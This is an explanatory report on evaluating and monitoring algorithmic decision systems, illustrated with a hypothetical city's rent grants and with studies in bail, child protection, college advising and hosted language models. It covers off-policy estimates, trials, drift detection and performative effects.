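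The simplest method is inverse propensity weighting. A propensity is the probability with which the logged policy took the action it took. The method keeps the logged cases in which the old policy happened to do what the new one would do, and gives more weight to those that were unlikely. Opinion pollsters do something similar when only one in ten people in some group replies and they count each reply ten times. In the notation of *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016), μ is the logged policy and π is the candidate. With X, D and Y as the case, the action and the outcome, the estimate is

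V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ Y × π(D | X) / μ(D | X)

Suppose the city's software chose at random, granting each group A household with probability 0.9 and each group B household with probability 0.1. The city wants to know what would have happened if it had granted only group B households. The table shows the expected results.

| Logged cases | Households | Became homeless | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
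| A, granted | 90 | 24.3 | 0 | 0 |
| A, not granted | 10 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
| B, granted | 10 | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| B, not granted | 90 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 46.1 | | 38 |

The estimate is 38 of 200 households, or 19%, which is correct. But it rests on only 20 households, each counted ten times. One more case of homelessness among those 20 would raise the estimate by 5 percentage points, to 24%, which is above the logged policy's own rate of 23%. A policy that prevents 8 cases a year would then look worse than the one it would replace. Chance alone would typically move the estimate by about 8 points in either direction.

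A policy that resembles the old one is much easier to evaluate. To evaluate "grant only A" from the same records, the city could use 180 households, each with a weight of about 1.1. If the records came from the equal lottery that the city once held, it could use 100 households to evaluate "grant only B", and one extra case would move the estimate by 1 point. Old records are least informative when the new policy is very different from the old one, which is also when an organisation most needs an estimate.

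#### Doubly robust estimates

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model of outcomes. The city fits a model that predicts how each household would do with and without a grant, and averages the predictions for the actions the new policy would take. It then measures the model's error for each of the 20 households that received those actions, and adds the weighted errors to the average. According to *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011), the estimate is unbiased if either the outcome model or the propensities are correct.

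Suppose the model wrongly predicts that 15% of group B households with a grant will become homeless, when the true figure is 8%. The model alone would then estimate 30 + 15 = 45 cases. Among the 10 granted households it predicts 1.5 cases, but 0.8 occur. Multiplying the error of −0.7 by the weight of 10 gives −7, which corrects the total to 38. Now suppose the model is right, but the city mistakes propensities of 0.1 for 0.2. Simple weighting would halve the estimate to 19 cases. The doubly robust estimate would stay at 38, because the model's average error is zero and remains zero when multiplied by the wrong weight.

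The method doesn't make up for missing data. Even with a correct model, one extra case among the 20 households moves the estimate by 5 points. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) proves more generally that the variance of a doubly robust estimate grows in proportion to one over the propensity.

#### When the estimates hold

Off-policy evaluation needs three conditions:

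- **Known propensities.** The city needs to know how likely each action was, which is easy if software drew lots and recorded the odds.
- **Overlap.** The old policy must sometimes have taken the actions that the new one would take. If the city had ranked households strictly by risk, the records would contain no group B household with a grant, and no formula could estimate how such households do.
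- **No hidden confounding.** Nothing outside the records may have influenced both the action and the outcome. If caseworkers had picked the 10 group B households that seemed best able to cope, those households would have done well partly for that reason, and the new policy would look better than it is.

One household's grant must also leave other households' outcomes alone, which fails if grants only help people outbid each other for flats.

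Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, measured how much these conditions matter for policies that, like the city's, treat a fixed share of cases. When estimated propensities replaced the true ones, the share of test settings in which simple weighting failed rose from 6.3% to between 37% and 63%, while doubly robust estimates hardly changed. In one set of tests, the failure rate rose from 8% to 32% as overlap fell and the old and new policies disagreed about more cases. Li simulated all the logged decisions and capped the weights at 50, so failure rates could be higher with real records.

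The same experiments show that choosing a rule and judging it on the same data can make the rule look better than it is. If the city tries fifty rules on one log, the winner's score will probably be partly luck. Li found that designing the rule on one part of the data and evaluating it on another reduced this bias by 58% to 92%, but the result then describes the method for producing rules, not the specific rule the city would use. Splitting the data only for the outcome model increased the bias.

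### When a person makes the final decision

In many systems the software only recommends, and a caseworker, judge or doctor decides. Validating the recommendations isn't enough, because the human chooses the action that affects people.

Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is better than your own judgement and overriding it when it isn't. The rate of agreement can't measure this. If software gives 100 recommendations and 80 are right, two caseworkers could each follow 80 and get different results. One might override the 20 wrong recommendations and get every case right, while the other overrides 20 right ones and gets only 60 cases right.

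Advice can also have no effect. *Targeting Labour Market Programmes* (Behncke, Frölich and Lechner, 2009) reports a 2005 trial in Swiss employment offices. The researchers' software predicted how many months of stable work each jobseeker would have over the next year under each type of programme. For one jobseeker, it predicted 6.7 months with no programme, 6.1 after computer training and 2.7 after a job-search course. The city lacks predictions like these, which compare actions. The researchers gave a random half of the regular caseworkers access to the software and left them free to ignore its predictions.

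Caseworkers looked at the predictions for only 37% of the jobseekers in the treatment group, and 21 caseworkers never looked at any. The programme they chose matched the top recommendation for 12% of jobseekers in that group. The rate was the same in the control group, for which the researchers had calculated recommendations without showing them to anybody. When the researchers counted any programme in the statistically best set as a match, the rate was 29% in both groups. Even when caseworkers had opened the predictions, there was no clear sign that they followed them more often.

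Behncke and colleagues ruled out that caseworkers already agreed with the software, since the control group's choices differed greatly from its recommendations. They suggest that caseworkers trusted their own experience more, or saw the tool as a threat to their independence. Caseworkers' goals probably mattered too. In a survey, only 25% of Swiss caseworkers named rapid return to work as their main aim for low-skilled clients, although the law gives it the most weight, and 40% named improving the client's personal situation. A caseworker with that aim had good reason to ignore a forecast of how many months the client would be employed. The trial couldn't show whether the recommendations were any good, because so few caseworkers acted on them.

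A more recent trial had a much better result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied an American child protection agency where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random selection of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They consulted it in at least 73% of decisions. Hospital admissions for injury were 21% lower than in the control group, although the agency investigated no more families overall.

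The teams didn't simply follow the score or investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills think the workers used the score as a summary of the family's history, which left them more time to discuss what had changed and whether a visit would help. Notes from the meetings support this explanation. If it is right, the workers were estimating the benefit of a visit, which a risk score leaves out. Grimon and Mills also calculate that the workers with the score did better than the score would have done alone. That claim is less certain than the fall in injuries, because the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided.

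A monitor that counted only agreement could have rated both tools as failures. Several differences between the tools may explain the results. The child protection score met a need that workers had expressed, and the workers understood what went into it and discussed it as a group. Two trials aren't enough to tell which of these differences mattered.

Overrides can also repair a bad policy. If the city's software ranks households by risk, a caseworker who moves one grant from group A to group B lowers the expected number of homeless households by 0.09. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a worker who has a limited number of such overrides, because housing is scarce and managers notice overrides. The worker should use one when the gain is greater than the expected value of saving it. With one override and two cases left, that value is the average gain from the last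 case. If half of all cases offer no gain and the rest offer 10 on average, the worker should use the override on the first case only if it offers at least 5. The worker should wait if a few cases offer enormous gains, but act early if gains are similar across cases.

The researchers compared the model with records from homelessness services in St. Louis. Caseworkers shifted their overrides towards a type of housing when places in it had recently become free, and they overrode the standard rule most often on Mondays and early in the financial year. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers had to infer the standard rule from past decisions, and staffing or the timing of new applications could also explain the Monday peak.

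These findings make it harder to say what the policy is. Two identical households may get different answers because one applied in a week when a place was free, so a test on a few typical cases could miss much of what caseworkers do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of algorithm-assisted college advising, recommends recording what the software recommended and how advisers used it. It also warns that experiments with online crowdworkers often fail to capture what professionals know, and that people may rely on a tool less once its false alarms increase. A log of the housing decisions would also need to include the number of free places. If busy weeks affect both who gets housing and how families fare, an off-policy estimate that doesn't adjust for them will be biased.

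## The case for validating the effects on people

Two caseworkers with the same software and the same rules can follow different policies in practice, so checking the written policy isn't enough. An organisation can also compare what happens to people when it uses the system with what would have happened otherwise. Liu and colleagues argue that evaluations should centre on this comparison. In their view, a city that installs a prediction model is changing its policy, much as if it had rewritten its eligibility rules, and should evaluate the model as it would any other social programme.

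The best argument for validating a system's effects on people is that accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary for helping them. Software could perfectly predict how much each household would gain from a grant, but it would help nobody if caseworkers ignored its predictions. A model that predicts poorly might still help by making decisions more consistent or increasing oversight. The effect also depends on the staff, services and money available, which a test of the model alone doesn't cover.

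There is also a moral argument. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* gives the example of a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies this rule consistently, it is arbitrary because it doesn't help the team win. Likewise, if a city's software does nothing to reduce homelessness, the families it turns away can object that its decisions are arbitrary.

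### Compared with what?

Y(1) and Y(0) stood for a household's outcome with and without a grant, and the same idea works for a whole system. Y(with) is a household's outcome if the city uses the software, and Y(without) is its outcome if the city does something else. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and the one that doesn't happen is the counterfactual. If Y is 1 for a household that becomes homeless and 0 for one that doesn't, the software's average benefit is E[Y(without) − Y(with)].

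The effect of the new policy differs from that of a grant, because some households would have received a grant anyway. Under the city's old lottery, each household had an even chance of a grant, so group B's risk of homelessness was 14%, midway between 20% without a grant and 8% with one. Giving every household in group B a grant lowers the group's risk to 8%, a drop of 6 percentage points, although a grant itself lowers a household's risk by 12.

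The result also depends on what the system is compared with. Ranking households by risk prevents 3 cases of homelessness a year compared with giving no grants, but leads to 4.5 more cases than the lottery did. A vendor could truthfully advertise the first figure and leave out the second.

Comparing a model with a simple rule may be a harder test than comparing it with the old process. Liu and colleagues use Johnson and Zhang's term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for the hand-written rules an agency would use without a model. If group A households owe more than a grant covers, the city could give grants to households whose debts a grant would clear, and that rule might pick out group B without any software.

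The city could also spend the software money on more grants. Giving grants to group B first prevents 4.5 more cases a year than the lottery. A lottery grant prevents 0.075 cases on average, so 60 extra lottery grants would also prevent 4.5 cases. If the software costs more than 60 grants a year, the city should fund the extra grants instead. Liu and colleagues cite theoretical work by Juan Perdomo, which finds that when resources are very scarce, adding more of them typically does more good than targeting them better.

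Universities face a similar choice between software and staff. Arnold Ventures' *Positive impacts on bachelor's degree receipt in a randomized controlled trial* describes a trial of Bottom Line, a programme that gives low-income American students one-to-one guidance on getting into college and graduating. Six years after random assignment, 55% of the students offered guidance had a bachelor's degree, compared with 47% of the control group. A university considering software to predict who will drop out should ask whether spending the same money on advisers would do more.

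### Four ways to make the comparison

Evaluators need something to stand in for the outcome that didn't happen. These are the main designs, from strongest to weakest.

| Design | What evaluators compare | What they assume |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | People, staff or offices that get the system by lot, and those that don't | Few people drop out, and the system doesn't affect the control group |
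| Regression discontinuity | Cases just above and just below a score cutoff | Nothing else changes at the cutoff, and nobody can push a case across it |
| Difference-in-differences | The change over time in a group that gets the system, and in one that doesn't | Without the system, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Before-and-after | Outcomes before and after launch | Nothing else that matters changed in the meantime |

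Suppose 43 households became homeless in the last year of the city's lottery and 38 in the first year of the new policy. A before-and-after comparison would estimate that the policy prevented 5 cases. But if the number in a similar city that kept its lottery fell from 43 to 41 over the same period, difference-in-differences would subtract that drop of 2 and estimate that the policy prevented only 3. With 200 households in each city, chance alone could produce either estimate.

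Liu and colleagues warn that new software is often introduced alongside other reforms. New Jersey's use of pretrial detention fell steeply after the state adopted a risk tool in 2017, but prosecutors in many places were changing their practices around then, so it is hard to say how much of such a fall the tool caused.

### What the trials found

Liu and colleagues cite a success from MAAPS (Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success), a randomised trial that began at 11 American public universities in 2016. The students came from low-income families or were the first generation in their family to attend college. Those in the treatment group had a dedicated adviser who contacted them before they asked for help, worked on a degree plan with them and responded to alerts, some from an analytics system. At Georgia State University, which led the project, 68% of the treatment group had graduated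 after six years, compared with 61% of the control group.

The full results are much less encouraging. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports that among the 10,037 students analyzed across all 11 universities, 70% of each group graduated. At the ten universities other than Georgia State, taken together, students in the treatment group did 1 or 2 percentage points worse.

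Georgia State's gain could be luck. Its p-value was 0.018, and if the programme had no effect anywhere, there would be about an 18% chance of at least one result that extreme among 11 universities. But Georgia State was the only university to run the programme for six years. The others stopped after three, and some never managed to offer every part of it. Rossman and colleagues think the shorter runs, the missing parts and the pandemic explain the disappointing overall result. The first two explanations are plausible, but the pandemic affected Georgia State as well.

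Even if the gain were certain, it could have come from smaller caseloads rather than from the predictions. Most MAAPS advisers started with 150 students or fewer, far below the usual caseload, and Bottom Line's results suggest that personal guidance can raise graduation rates considerably. Testing whether the predictions helped would require a third group of students whose advisers had light caseloads but no alerts.

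Other trials have tested the score by itself. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a lottery determined whether judges saw a defendant's risk score in cases between 2017 and 2019. Liu and colleagues report that seeing the score had a negligible overall effect on judges' decisions, and that defendants' outcomes differed little as a result. Grimon and Mills's child protection trial tested a score in the same way and found a clear fall in injuries, so a score's effect seems to depend heavily on how staff use it.

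### Evidence from cutoffs and new laws

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System predicts which pupils are at risk of dropping out. No trial preceded it, so Perdomo and co-authors relied on existing records, including a comparison of pupils on either side of a score cutoff. According to Liu and colleagues, the Perdomo study suggested that the system had weak or null effects on pupils' success. The study also found that knowing a pupil's school and district was as useful for targeting help as knowing the pupil's individual risk score, so a simple rule might have worked as well.

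A regression discontinuity only measures the effect near the cutoff, so it would miss any benefit to pupils at much higher risk. The design can also fail when staff know where the cutoff is. Liu and colleagues cite research in child welfare in which caseworkers altered the information they entered to get the result they wanted. The city with the rent grants couldn't use the design because its software only gives scores of 30% and 20%, so no households fall just above or below a cutoff.

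Kentucky shows more clearly how a system changes decisions. Judges there could already see risk predictions before June 2011, when a new law added a recommendation to set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. High-risk defendants did not get this recommendation, so they could serve as a comparison group. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that the law increased decisions to set no money bail by 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants.

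The law also required judges to consider the predictions, which they had already been doing in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% among defendants near the cutoff, probably because a judge who follows a recommendation gets less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. This strongly supports Liu and colleagues' argument, because judges made very different decisions once a recommendation came with the prediction, even though the method of calculating risk stayed the same.

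But these are effects on judges' decisions, and the effect on defendants may be smaller because some defendants who have to pay bail can afford it and go home anyway. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%, but would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the recommendations.

*No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) measured the effects of a Kentucky programme that automatically released people arrested for low-level offences, without bail. The programme reduced total hours in detention by 43%, but the share of people who missed a court date rose by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance. Whether the programme was an improvement depends on how bad a missed court date is compared with time in jail.

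### When harm makes a model look accurate

A system can harm people while its accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has severe side effects, so the hospital decides to limit it to the patients likely to live longest. A model trained on past records correctly predicts that patients with slow-growing tumours survive longer. But in this example radiotherapy works on fast-growing tumours and does nothing for slow-growing ones, so the new policy withholds it from the patients it would help.

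The example has no figures, but invented ones show how the accuracy improves:

| | Patients | Alive after 6 months if everyone is treated | Alive after 6 months if the model decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 60 | 60 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Model's AUC | | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The new policy withholds treatment from exactly the patients who would benefit from it, and 20 more people die within six months. Their deaths widen the gap in survival between the two groups, which raises the AUC. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the launch had gone well.

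A calibration check would detect the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the hospital might treat this as ordinary drift and retrain the model on the new records. The retrained model would predict 20% and be perfectly calibrated, and doctors would seem to have even more reason to withhold treatment.

A beneficial system can also look inaccurate. Once every household in group B has a grant, only 8% become homeless, so the city's score of 20% looks much too high. The 12-point error is the reduction in homelessness that the grants achieved. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is perfectly calibrated both before and after launch, using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either nobody's treatment changed, or it changed only for people on whom the change had no effect.

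The proof covers a simple setting, with a single yes-or-no feature, a past policy that treated everybody or nobody, and a mix of patients that stays the same. In that setting, whether the AUC rises or falls can show whether a policy helped. If a hospital used to treat nobody and now treats high-risk patients, a falling AUC is a good sign. Real hospitals rarely have such simple histories, so van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, which gives the model to a random selection of doctors and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Randomising doctors rather than patients also avoids the problem that a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start treating the others differently.

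### Slow, local and expensive

The most serious objection is that a trial could take too long to be practical. Suppose the city wants to compare its lottery with giving grants to group B first. It should expect 21.25% of households to become homeless under the lottery and 19% under the new policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false positive, it would need about 10,000 households, which would take 50 years at 200 households a year.

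Testing the grants is much easier than testing the whole policy. About 250 households would be enough to show that a grant helps group B, and about 2,500 to show that it helps group B more than it helps group A. A dozen cities could recruit 2,500 households in about a year if they pooled their results. The city may not need a new trial for group B, because its old lottery assigned grants at random. Three years of lottery records, if the city kept them, would cover 300 group B households.

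A trial also need not deny people help they would otherwise get. A city with 100 grants for 200 households must turn half of them away with or without a trial. When several households tie for the last few grants, drawing lots between them is fair and creates a small trial with almost no extra work. Trials of a score are often easier to justify than trials of an action, because the decision-maker still chooses what to do. In Dane County, for example, judges remained free to release or detain whomever they chose.

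A trial's results in one place may not hold in another, as the difference between Georgia State and the other MAAPS universities suggests. They also may not hold when a programme expands. Liu and colleagues describe a digital health programme that did well in a pilot but was ineffective in a larger trial, because its limited staff took longer to reach each patient as numbers grew. Doctors may also pay more attention to a tool when they know somebody is studying it. These are good reasons to repeat trials, but not to rely on accuracy instead, since the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model also varied between hospitals.

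#### Harms that nobody measured

A trial can only detect the harms its designers thought to record. If the Kentucky release study had counted only hours in jail, the missed court dates would not have appeared in its results. Some harms also occur outside the decision the system was built for, as when pretrial risk scores affect plea bargaining.

Recording everything and looking for problems afterwards creates false alarms. In MAAPS, first-generation students in the treatment group were 2 percentage points less likely to have graduated or still be enrolled after six years. Rossman and colleagues couldn't explain this, and a further test suggested it might be due to chance. The sensible compromise is to name the main benefits and harms in advance and treat any other apparent effect as a reason to investigate further. Liu and colleagues also want evaluators to use qualitative evidence, which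 can reveal problems nobody thought to measure.

#### Groups that lose

An average gain can hide harm to one group. Compared with the lottery, giving grants to group B first prevents 6 cases of homelessness in group B but causes 1.5 more cases in group A, whose households no longer have any chance of a grant. The city may reasonably decide that the overall gain justifies the harm to group A.

A system's effects can differ between groups, even when every group gains. At Georgia State, 70% of Black students in the treatment group graduated, compared with 55% in the control group. Among other students, the rates were 69% and 68%. Black students also received more of the advising, which may partly explain the difference. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

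Reporting results by group helps, but it requires even larger trials. The city would need about 29,000 group A households to reliably detect that group's loss of 1.5 percentage points. It could calculate the loss much more easily from its own policy. It knows that group A used to get half the grants and now gets none, so it only needs an estimate of how much a grant helps group A.

Logs of decisions are just as useful when a trial finds no effect. The Dane County researchers recorded what judges decided as well as what defendants did, so they could see that the scores had barely changed the decisions. If they had recorded only the outcomes, they could not have told whether judges had ignored the scores or had acted on them without improving the outcomes.

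## Can drift be detected before its harm shows?

A trial shows how a system worked with the applicants, rents and staff of one period, and all of these can change after the trial ends. With drift monitoring, an organisation checks for such changes while the system runs. It can detect a change in the cases or the decisions early, because it can log both on the same day. To detect a change in how cases turn out, it has to wait for outcomes, and some of the harm has usually happened by then.

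### Three kinds of drift

Each record has features X, an action D and an outcome Y. If the action depends only on the features, the probability of any combination of the three is

P(X, D, Y) = P(X) × π(D | X) × P(Y | X, D)

Data drift is a change in P(X), the mix of cases. In the city with the rent grants, for example, twice as many group B households might apply. Policy drift is a change in π(D | X), the action the system takes on the same kind of case. Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X), the outcome for a given kind of case. For example, higher rents might increase group B's risk without a grant from 20% to 26%.

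Concept drift and policy drift are easy to confuse, because P(Y | X) is an average over the actions people received:

P(Y | X) = Σ π(d | X) × P(Y | X, d), summed over the actions d

If more households in group B get grants, fewer of them become homeless, so P(Y | X) changes even though rents and the effect of a grant stay the same. A monitor that uses only features and outcomes would report this as concept drift. An organisation needs a log of its actions to distinguish the effect of giving more grants from concept drift.

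### Changes in the cases

Lenders routinely check for data drift. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes the question they ask, which is whether the customers a bank used to build its credit scorecard still resemble its customers today. The usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts cases into bands and compares each band's share now, q, with its share when the bank built the scorecard, p:

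PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q / p), summed over the bands

If the number of group B households doubles, group A's share falls from 50% to 33%, group B's rises from 50% to 67%, and the population stability index (PSI) is 0.12. A common rule of thumb treats a PSI below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

The rule of thumb ignores sample size. In a city with 20 applicants a month, the PSI would exceed 0.1 in about one month in nine by chance alone. A two-sample test avoids this problem by calculating how often chance would produce a difference as large as the one observed. But with enough data, it detects differences too small to matter. With 200,000 households in each sample, it would usually detect a change from 50% to 50.5%.

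Neither method shows whether a shift does any harm. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to raise an alarm only when a shift makes a model less accurate, without waiting for outcomes. The method creates many slightly different versions of the model that all fit the training data reasonably well. These versions mostly agree on familiar cases and disagree more where the training data give little guidance. For each of many batches of familiar cases, the method records the highest rate at which any version disagreed with the main model. It then raises an alarm if the highest rate for a new batch is in the top 10% of those recorded.

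One test of a drift monitor used a model that predicts whether a hospital patient will die within 14 days. When the model was trained on data from before 2018 and run on later patients, its accuracy hardly fell and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. When it was trained on patients aged 18 to 52 and older patients were then added, its accuracy clearly fell and the monitor detected the change.

Small samples gave much noisier results. In a heart disease dataset with patients from different hospitals, the monitor detected the harmful shift 38% of the time with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50. A test that only checked whether the patients had changed detected it 98% of the time with 50 patients, but such a test can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

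No label-free method can detect concept drift that does not change the features. If rents rise and group B's risk climbs to 26%, the applications may look the same as before. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) cites proofs that nobody can predict a loss of accuracy with certainty without outcomes, and Nguyen and colleagues' guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data changed. A label-free alarm is therefore a good reason to collect outcomes sooner, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the model still works.

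### Changes in the outcomes

A control chart tracks errors over time and raises an alarm when they go beyond a set limit. One kind, the cumulative sum chart (CUSUM), is good at finding small changes that persist. Each month it adds the number of bad outcomes above what the model predicted, minus an allowance, and it never lets the total fall below zero:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − m − k)

Here x_t is the number of bad outcomes in month t, m is the number predicted and k is the allowance. The chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit, h.

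Suppose a national agency scores 100 group B households a month and has no grants to give them. It expects 20 of each month's 100 to become homeless and sets an allowance of 3, so only months with more than 23 cases add to the total. If the true risk rises to 26%, an average month has 26 cases and adds 3.

| Limit h | Average delay after results start to worsen | Average time between false alarms |
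|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 to 3 months | About 2½ years |
| 10 | About 4 months | About 15 years |

The higher limit gives far fewer false alarms and delays the alarm by less than two months. The forecast's length causes a much longer delay, because the agency predicts homelessness within a year and so has complete results for each month's households only 12 months after scoring them. With the higher limit, the alarm would come about 16 months after rents rose. By then the agency would have given about 1,600 households scores that were too low. The agency could get an earlier warning by counting something that happens sooner, such as missed rent payments, if these reliably precede homelessness.

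Ordinary statistical tests raise too many false alarms when an organisation repeats them. If the agency ran a separate test each month with a 5% chance of a false alarm, it would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm over a year. Sequential tests keep the total chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit, however often the agency checks the results.

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) proposes a sequential test for organisations that have few outcomes. The test raises an alarm when a model's average error has clearly risen above its original level by more than an agreed tolerance, so changes too small to matter don't trigger it. A second model estimates the missing outcomes, and a small set of true outcomes is used to correct its errors. This would suit an agency that could trace only a few hundred households,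 but the agency would still have to wait for those households' outcomes.

### When successful help looks like drift

Performativity occurs when a prediction prompts an action that changes the predicted outcome. The city's score for group B was correct, but the rent grants made it look too high. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that many decision-support systems are meant to make their own predictions false in this way. Monitoring may therefore report their success as decay. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) warns that retraining on the good outcomes can make a model underestimate the risk for people who don't get help.

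Checking predictions only on untreated patients can still raise false alarms, as Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) explain in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*. These patients are disproportionately those with low predicted risk, and doctors treat different patients as their trust in the model changes.

The city would have the same problem. Suppose it returns to the random policy that gave grants to 90% of group A and 10% of group B. The households without grants are then 10 from group A and 90 from group B, and 21 of these 100 should become homeless. If the policy changes to 70% and 30%, the households without grants are 30 from group A and 70 from group B, and 23 should become homeless. The homelessness rate among households without grants has risen, although no household's risk has changed.

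Checking each group separately solves this. Among households without grants, 30% of group A and 20% of group B become homeless under both policies, as the score predicts. The check works because the software draws lots within each group. If caseworkers chose whom to help using information outside the records, the households without grants would no longer represent their group, and the problem of selective labels would return.

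Even with a lottery, the check on group A would be weak. Only 10 of its households go without a grant each year under the first policy, so chance could easily produce 1 or 5 cases instead of the expected 3. Feng and colleagues used simulations to study how too much trust in a model can delay the detection of its failures. One likely reason is that when doctors treat every patient with a high score, there are no untreated high-scoring patients left to test the model on.

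*Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) argues that a model's average performance may be the wrong thing to monitor. An organisation that wants to limit how many people a faulty model affects could instead monitor a group for which it still has reliable outcome data, and catch a failure there sooner.

Performativity can also make a fair model look unfair. *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed* (2022) shows that a model can satisfy a fairness criterion on its training data and fail it once people act on its predictions. Once group B gets all the city's grants, the score looks too high for that group but still exactly right for group A. An auditor who didn't know about the grants might conclude that the score was biased against group B. The paper recommends predicting what would happen without the intervention, and judging both accuracy and fairness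 against that. This is sound advice, but the organisation has to estimate an outcome it can't observe for anyone it helps.

### Changes in the decisions

Policy drift should be the easiest kind to catch early, because each decision goes into the log as soon as the system makes it. But the city will catch it only if it counts the right thing. Suppose the software changes from the first random policy to the second.

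| | Grants before | Grants after | Expected homeless before | Expected homeless after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 households) | 90 | 70 | 27.3 | 27.9 |
| Group B (100 households) | 10 | 30 | 18.8 | 16.4 |
| Both | 100 | 100 | 46.1 | 44.3 |

The overall grant rate stays at 50% because the number of grants is fixed. The change wouldn't show in the outcomes either, because the expected total falls by 1.8 cases, while chance alone typically moves the total by about 6.

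The change shows up quickly in the grant rates within each group. After three months the software would have handled about 25 group B households and given grants to 7 or 8 of them, where the old policy would have given 2 or 3. Under the old policy, 7 or more grants would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The city would detect the drift long before it learned what had happened to any of these households.

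This drift is an improvement because it prevents 1.8 more cases of homelessness a year. If the policy had drifted the other way, until every grant went to group A, the expected total would have risen to 47. An alarm based on grant rates would go off in both cases, so it shows only that the policy has changed. The city should still investigate a change that helps, because nobody decided to make it, it may break a rule that puts the neediest first, and its cause may later lead to something worse.

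#### Replaying a frozen set of cases

Group rates reveal drift only between groups that somebody thought to compare. Replay avoids this limitation. The organisation runs a fixed set of cases through the system after every update and looks for actions that have changed. Because the cases stay the same, a change in the mix of applicants can't affect the result.

*RADE* (2026), which proposes a framework for the safe use of language models, measures the difference between two versions as the share of cases on which they choose different outcomes:

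D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

The function g_t(x) gives the action version t takes on case x, such as answering a question or passing it to a person. *RADE* calls for inspecting the cases behind a value above zero, since an update may improve decisions. The measure misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same, so a separate check must test whether the answers are correct.

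If a system's outputs are partly random, two runs can differ even though nothing has changed. The city's software gives a group A household a grant 90% of the time, so two runs of the same policy disagree on that household 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of the time. The figure for group B is also 18%. The drifted policy gives a group A household a grant only 70% of the time, so when the city compares it with the old policy, the disagreement rises to 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34%. The city needs the 18% baseline to recognize that 34% is alarming. It would learn more by running each case many times. In 100 runs, a single group A household would get about 90 grants under the old policy and about 70 under the new one.

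Replay tests only the software, so it can't reveal that caseworkers have started to override more recommendations, or that another department has changed how it fills in a field before the data reach the system. The frozen cases also become less typical as applicants change, so *RADE* recommends testing each update on a fresh set as well. The city would need both replay and the grant rates from its live log.

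### Language models that change without notice

Replay matters even more when an organisation rents part of its system from another company. The city might use a hosted language model to sort applicants' letters into categories. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) warns that providers change their models, safety policies and servers while the address and version that customers use stay the same. The city could therefore end up using a different model from the one it approved, without having changed anything itself. *Silent Updates* (2026) points out that the model named in compliance documents might then no longer be the one making the decisions.

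*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and co-authors tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. The paper also cites work by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when the same version was asked the same question again. So if 5% of answers change in a replay test, the model itself might not have changed.

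Running a full set of cases every hour would be expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) introduces a much cheaper test. It sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token, which is a word or part of a word. The test uses the log probabilities that some providers return for the most likely tokens, which are the numbers the model uses to choose among them. These numbers vary between identical requests, so the test averages several samples from each of two periods and measures the gap between the averages. It then shuffles the samples between the periods many times to estimate how often chance produces a gap that large.

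In laboratory tests, the method could detect a single step of further training. Hourly monitoring of one model would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods. The method was then used to monitor 189 endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, for more than four months. Under a stricter rule designed to avoid false alarms, it flagged 37 suspected changes, almost one per endpoint per year, but none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

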